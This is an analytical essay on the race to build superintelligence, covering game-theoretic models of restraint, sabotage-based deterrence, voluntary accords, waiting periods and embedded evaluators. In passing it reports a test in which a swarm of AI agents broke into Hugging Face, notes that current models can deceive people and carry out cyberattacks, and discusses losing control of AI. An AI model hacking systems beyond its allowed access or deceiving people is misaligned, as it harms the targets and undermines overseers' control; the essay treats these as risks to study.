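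The last danger is that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely to succeed, unless the AI followed constitutional principles that its operators could not override. Working out such principles takes time and public debate, which a secret race does not allow. A RAND exercise provides some evidence of how this might begin. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

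This objection weakens the claim that an American victory would protect democracy, but it doesn't make the two possible winners equivalent. Katzke and Futerman themselves would prefer a world dominated by the United States to one dominated by China or Russia, if the United States remained a liberal democracy.

Rendall and his co-authors also raise the simpler possibility that the state that starts the race will lose it. Aschenbrenner's own evidence supports them. He wrote in 2024 that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He thought China could outbuild America and steal the methods it lacked. He meant this as a warning against complacency, but it is also a reason not to provoke China into trying.

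### How much trust restraint requires

Even if a race is bad for everyone, a state might join it for fear of being the only one to hold back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States could build superintelligence now but sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that just as bad as losing control. It will therefore build, because building carries the smaller risk. If it were sure that China would also hold back, it would prefer not to build.

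In this example, the United States has to be more than 90% sure that China will hold back. Katzke and Futerman, however, argue that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. To illustrate, they give each state a score of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone scores 2, and a state that holds back alone scores 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too.

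The two examples differ so much because they assume different outcomes for a state that races alone. In the table of scores, that state gets only a fifth of what mutual restraint would bring. In the earlier example, it avoids disaster nine times out of ten. Weak checks are therefore enough only if racing would probably go badly even for a state with no rival close behind. Katzke and Futerman believe it would, because of the dangers of war, lost control and tyranny, but they don't estimate any of these.

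Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same kind of game by revising the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing. They lower the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because dominance might not follow. With only these changes, a state still never does worse by racing, since it gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back only when they also raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mainly to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

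Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached this result more directly. A state that races alone can also lose control of its AI, so the catastrophic risks should lower the score for racing alone too. They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to do so. They consider such certainty unrealistic, since a state's own choice affects what its rival does.

Katzke and Futerman think a state could tell whether its rival was cheating, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would need very large data centres. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were automating AI research with the same kinds of models they sell to customers. An agreement between two states would also leave out everyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes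 in 37 countries, and warn that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

States that can't trust one another might rely on threats. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack one another because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate the world through superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and use physical force only as a last resort.

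Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage has to work before the project succeeds. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes an argument similar to Tan's about the "suicide region" and concludes that the usual logic of deterrence no longer holds if the first AGI gives its owner an overwhelming advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to act while they can still stop a rival. They think the world is already approaching this situation and suggest ways to keep it stable, such as telling rivals in advance how a confrontation would escalate, building data centres far from cities and being open about what happens there.

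The threat works only if a state can detect a bid for dominance in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Satellites can detect a data centre, but they can't detect a new training method or show how capable the AI inside has become. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a government might wrongly conclude that its rival was training its most advanced AI at a particular site, attack the site, and start a nuclear war.

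Rivals also need to agree on what would justify sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, finds the proposed limits unclear and hard to monitor. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI may go from a useful research assistant to a threat to every government through a series of ordinary product releases. Acting early makes a state look like the aggressor, but it may be too late if the state waits.

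Finally, the threat has to be believable without leading to all-out war. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, think it fails this test, for reasons one of them summarises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that the two countries' intelligence about each other's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. They also argue that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, so the threat might encourage racing.

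Covert sabotage is less dangerous than an open attack, but it may not remain possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the leading projects to become much harder to penetrate, partly because their own AI will find and fix security flaws. That would leave only the most dangerous threat, physical attack. They argue that even successful sabotage would only delay development, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until developers no longer needed huge data centres.

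AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal against the charge by Rehman and his colleagues that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". It argues that the bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that stopping it is self-defence. It acknowledges that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but predicts that opinion will change, as it did about mutual assured destruction. This answers the moral objection better than the practical ones, because a government entitled to carry out a threat may still be unable to, or too frightened to try.

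MAIM is also a prediction that great powers will stop rivals by force out of fear for their own survival, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains. If the prediction is right, racing is dangerous whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. If RAND's researchers are right that such attacks would be impractical, both the case for MAIM and Katzke and Futerman's warning that racing leads to preventive war are weaker. Even then, a threat too weak to stop a project could start a war by mistake.

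Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about deterrence. It might give researchers and governments several more years, and cooperation could help them use those years well. But it could also create enough hostility to make cooperation impossible. States might even train their AI to seek power over rivals, which would make losing control of it more dangerous.

A state can also prepare for a rival's success without racing or threatening anyone. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They believe that expecting an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous. Their strategy makes sense only if preparation can keep a rival from turning its lead into dominance.

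Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research with rivals, since no state benefits when another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing of this kind doesn't require a treaty and would reduce the danger even if the race continued.

### What the two sides would have to settle

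Katzke and Futerman's example can show how much the choice to race depends on a few disputed facts. Suppose a state is sure to finish first if it decides to build superintelligence, and faces no risk of war. It cares only about avoiding a loss of control and a rival's victory, and it thinks a rival's AI would have a 10% chance of escaping control. If the state holds back, the rival might still build superintelligence. The table shows how likely that must be for building to be the state's better choice.

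| The state's own chance of losing control | If a rival's victory is as bad as losing control | If it is a quarter as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | More than 2% | More than 6% |
| 10% | More than 10% | More than 31% |
| 30% | More than 30% | More than 92% |

If the rival has a 20% chance of building, as in the original example, a state in the top row should build and a state in the bottom row should not, whichever view it takes of the rival. In the middle row, the answer depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. Accounting for the possibility of war or defeat would make building less attractive in every row.

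Nobody knows which row is right. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such AI would not necessarily escape control. Rendall and his co-authors quote Rose Hadshar's review from the same year, which concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

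How bad a rival's victory would be is partly a moral question. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the remote possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as the opposite attitude, and fear that officials who share it might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner would presumably consider permanent totalitarian rule nearly as bad as extinction. Someone who expects even a very powerful dictatorship to soften or collapse eventually would consider a rival's victory much less bad, and should be less willing to race.

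A government has more influence over whether it would use a lead to improve safety. Doing so might move it from the middle row of the table to the top one, while using the lead only to get further ahead might move it to the bottom row. It could make the safer choice more likely by deciding in advance which test results would halt development and giving someone outside the project the power to enforce the halt. Otherwise, the argument that a lead improves safety depends on leaders choosing to stop just when they think they are about to win.

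## Attempts to slow the race by agreement

A developer has more reason to slow down if its rivals will do the same. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that make this kind of cooperation easier. One is high trust, meaning that each developer expects the others to cooperate. The other four concern what each developer stands to gain or lose:

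- Shared upside: everyone gains a lot if all of them cooperate.
- Low exposure: a developer loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- Low advantage: a developer gains little by racing while the others hold back.
- Shared downside: everyone loses a lot if all of them race.

The coordination game described earlier shows how much each of these can help. Each side scores 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 2.5 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these scores, a developer should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. Raising either score for holding back by one point, or lowering either score for racing by one point, reduces that threshold.

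| Condition | Change in score | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | None | 80% |
| Shared upside | Both hold back: 3 becomes 4 | 57% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone: 0 becomes 1 | 67% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone: 2.5 becomes 1.5 | 57% |
| Shared downside | Both race: 2 becomes 1 | 67% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, where a side that races while the other holds back scores 4, no amount of trust is enough to prevent a race, so an agreement also has to change the payoffs.

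Askell and colleagues thought that some of the pressure to race came from mistakes. Developers might wrongly believe that they can ignore safety risks, or care too much about beating a rival and too little about how well they do themselves. They might also think their interests conflict more than they do. Correcting these mistakes takes little effort, but it helps only if each side knows that the other has corrected them too.

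### Sharing the winner's profits

Tan's idea that the winner could promise the loser part of the prize has a commercial predecessor in *The Windfall Clause* (2019), which proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits. The clause would cover only profits that a firm could not earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. The money would go toward benefiting humanity broadly, and particularly toward reducing any harm done by the AI that generated it.

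A promise like this could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In the RAND model's example, first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and the catastrophe is a loss of 10. If the winner gives away 30, of which 10 benefits the loser, first place is worth 70 and second place 30. The gain from racing then falls from 16 to 8. Because 8 is less than the loss from the catastrophe, each side now prefers to hold back if the other does.

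The best time to sign a windfall clause is early, when no company knows whether it will win and the promise costs little in expectation. But the winner has to pay much later, when keeping the promise would cost it the most and it may also have the most power to break it. OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped investors' returns, and it dropped the cap long before it had any windfall to share. The clause also does nothing to reassure a government that fears conquest more than poverty. It would probably work best among companies that remain subject to the same courts.

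### From an open letter to a three-step plan

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of several competing developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). Amodei, Pachocki and Sutskever signed it.

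The signatories wanted only the ability to slow down, a much weaker demand than an actual slowdown. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms, saying that AI might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. A company gives up nothing by saying this. But the letter let more than a thousand people at rival companies show one another that they had the same worry, which is a start toward trust. Mowshowitz argued that if nobody laid the groundwork in advance, cooperation would be too late, or possible only by much worse means.

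In September Amodei called for slowing down immediately, because AI was speeding up AI research and because in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could now make good use of the time. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

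His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

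Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second could violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually lead to higher prices or worse products. A court could view a pact among AI companies to improve their models more slowly in much the same way, whatever its purpose. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

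Competition law therefore makes it hard for companies to work something out between themselves, as Hassabis and Amodei discussed at Davos. A government can solve this by exempting safety agreements from the law, or by imposing the same limit on every company so that no agreement is needed. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed the September call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). That is encouraging, but each of them may have backed a slowdown knowing that the law would not let him arrange it.

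### The White House Accord

The government's first response was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Some accounts mention only five chief executives, because Brockman is OpenAI's president. Despite its name, the accord is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human ability. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

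The signatories agreed that a company building frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and deployment. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
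4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The tech CEOs who signed a voluntary White House AI safety accord also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Several of the companies' existing practices already met the accord's recommendations, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. A company could comply fully and still double its pace, provided its controls kept up. The accord also does less than it could to build trust, because the auditors report to the company's own board. Rivals need reassurance before they will slow down, but they don't necessarily learn what the auditors found.

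There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". Trump also said that AI firms should police themselves. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and the signatories left open the possibility of making it law. Amodei said after the meeting that everybody needed to work together to win the AI race "and win safely", which suggests that the participants did not think they had agreed to stop racing.

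Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the harm from AI would require regulation, legal liability and a fundamental change in "the race dynamics". Liability can help change those dynamics because it reduces the advantage of cutting corners. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But a court can award damages only after the harm, and only to the extent that the company can pay. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a firm that expects to win everything, or to cause a disaster that no court would survive.

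### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement, and another provision would slow progress more generally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test the models. The law would also block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

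The speed limit is the most novel part. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the abilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The rule targets the feedback that could turn a small lead into a large one, and the developer could still study the new model during the wait.

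Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that advance the frontier to safety work such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

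The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's proposed slowdown is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is somewhere near. Amodei, he writes, proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to about 85, when he ought to stop the car. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where nobody can stop it. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

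Even that may be too generous, since it assumes that research stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because developers keep working with their previous model, which is only slightly worse.

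By these estimates, the proposed law would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Each of the first 14 days of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days, and each of the next 46 by about 1.9. If the benefit of an extra day does not start to rise again, a year's delay would require a wait of at least six months. Amodei's agency could impose a wait that long, but only if it were willing to hold a company's best model back from research for half a year at a time. The estimates depend on the same uncertain inputs as the model's other forecasts. If very fast progress never happens, the wait will have less effect, but the extra time will also be less urgently needed.

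Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and an experiment. Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must too. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei would reply that he is not on that track. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So the two men disagree mainly about how likely disaster is, and less about what a company should do if disaster is likely.

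### What someone would have to check

Outsiders cannot see whether a company is observing a waiting period, because the company has the same model on the same chips during the wait and after it. To check compliance, an inspector would need to find out when training finished, whether the new model was significantly more capable than the last, and what employees and AI agents were using it for.

The last of these is the most difficult. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum. At one end, AI models write code for filtering data or help chips do arithmetic more efficiently, which companies have let them do for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor without human involvement. A law has to draw a line somewhere between them, and a developer under pressure will interpret it in its own favour. The developer might also divide one large improvement into several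 small ones, none significant enough to trigger the law.

Embedded evaluators could catch much of this. They could read logs of how a company uses its models, talk to staff, and examine training methods as well as finished systems. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, where six months of secret racing gained a firm three months, evaluators who caught it after two weeks would cut that gain to one week, leaving the firm little reason to race in secret.

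Any limit on the pace of AI progress would require measuring that pace, and METR has already shown that outsiders can do this at a company. According to ABC News, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself.

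In October Anthropic gave six METR employees lasting access of the kind it had promised. Under the terms it described in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that cover four organisations, including METR. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

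With access to both companies, METR could tell each that the other was keeping to a limit without revealing how either trains its models. But so far the evaluators have had no common limit to check, and both companies let them in voluntarily. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to stay may hesitate to accuse it of cheating, which is a good reason to make access a legal requirement, as Amodei proposes.

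### Whether restraint costs a company its lead

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. At the pace METR measured, AI systems now improve about as much on some tasks in six weeks as they did in three months a year ago.

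The full cost could be lower because Anthropic continues to sell its current models, and better alignment and security may make the next one easier to release. Outsiders also cannot tell how much work the company would have done in November if it had begun on time.

A legally required wait would hurt the leading company less than a voluntary one. If the leader waits 60 days and its rivals don't, it loses that time from its lead. When every company has to wait, each new model is delayed equally and the leader stays about as many months ahead. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the law removes most of the exposure and, if the penalties are serious and enforced, also reduces the advantage of defecting.

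Amodei has long hoped that rivals would copy good practices without a law requiring it, which he calls a "race to the top". He says companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when people who turned down their job offers tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators, about two months after Anthropic's promise, are consistent with this. But the July break-in gave OpenAI its own reasons to let in outside evaluators, so it may not have been following Anthropic's example.

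Rivals would give up much more by delaying a training run than by matching a team of evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier, but he wrote only days after the November announcement, too soon to tell whether any competitor would delay a training run of its own. He supports much of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind it. A company that has to stay near the front to set an example speeds up its rivals as well as raising their standards, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

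Some critics go further and want the leading companies to stop altogether, even if their rivals don't. Häggström calls this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin wrote critical replies. If Anthropic alone stopped, followers would have no new Claude models to learn from, so more than one company would slow down. But OpenAI had an equally good model in October, which followers could still have copied. The case for a unilateral stop therefore relies mostly on raising awareness, in the hope that such a dramatic step would persuade governments to restrain everyone else.

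### Who profits from going slowly

Restraint may also be good for business. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. A company that markets itself as careful may gain customers and recruits from such an announcement, and helping to write a law gives it a better chance of influencing the rules.

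Restraint can still be useful if its motive is commercial. When caution is profitable, companies need less trust in one another to be cautious, which amounts to low exposure. But a commercial motive makes the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a real loss. That willingness would be tested if a rival released a much better model in December and Anthropic's customers began to leave.

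David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit, according to *AI leaders beg*. The charge has some merit. Testing and auditing cost about the same for large and small companies, so they burden newcomers most. Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips, which would hurt his Chinese competitors.

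Other parts of the plan fit the accusation less well. The waiting period applies only to models that significantly advance the frontier, so it restrains the leaders and gives everyone behind them a chance to catch up. Companies that want to capture a regulator usually ask for a single national law that overrides stricter state ones, and for protection from lawsuits if they obey it. Mowshowitz reports with approval that Amodei opposes both. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

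Even if Sacks is partly right, the plan may not be a bad one. In most of the models described earlier, a race among fewer developers is safer, so a rule that kept newcomers out might reduce the risk of a catastrophe while raising the price of AI. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how large the risk is, which is the underlying disagreement between Sacks and Amodei.

### If China does not follow

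An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a general pause for this reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still defends a slower pace, arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China by other means, such as export controls.

The available figures partly support him. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, and Epoch AI's average was seven. If a 60-day wait delayed American superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months, it would use up more than half of a seven-month lead but not all of it. The wait might also slow Chinese developers, who learn from American models and would get the next ones later. A delay of a whole year, however, would exceed the average lead. Without China's cooperation, a government that insists on staying ahead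 could adopt the small version of the plan but probably not the version that would satisfy Häggström.

The export controls that help preserve the American lead may also make cooperation harder. They reduce the risk to the American government if China cheats, but they increase the risk to China if it slows down, because it would already be behind. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping the controls. He would need to offer China something in return, such as safety research or a share of the benefits, but the five principles in the November essay are about American law.

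Contacts between the two governments in 2026 were modest. At a summit in New Delhi in February, both endorsed a declaration calling for secure and trustworthy AI. The declaration, signed by 86 countries, contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, a move Amodei welcomed in a footnote.

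A hotline might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, the Chinese government would urgently need to ask whether anyone had ordered the attack. Using the hotline regularly could also build some of the trust necessary for a larger agreement. But it would not let either government check how fast the other is moving, and neither has offered to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Amodei's third step therefore still lacks the means of verification he considers essential to the first.
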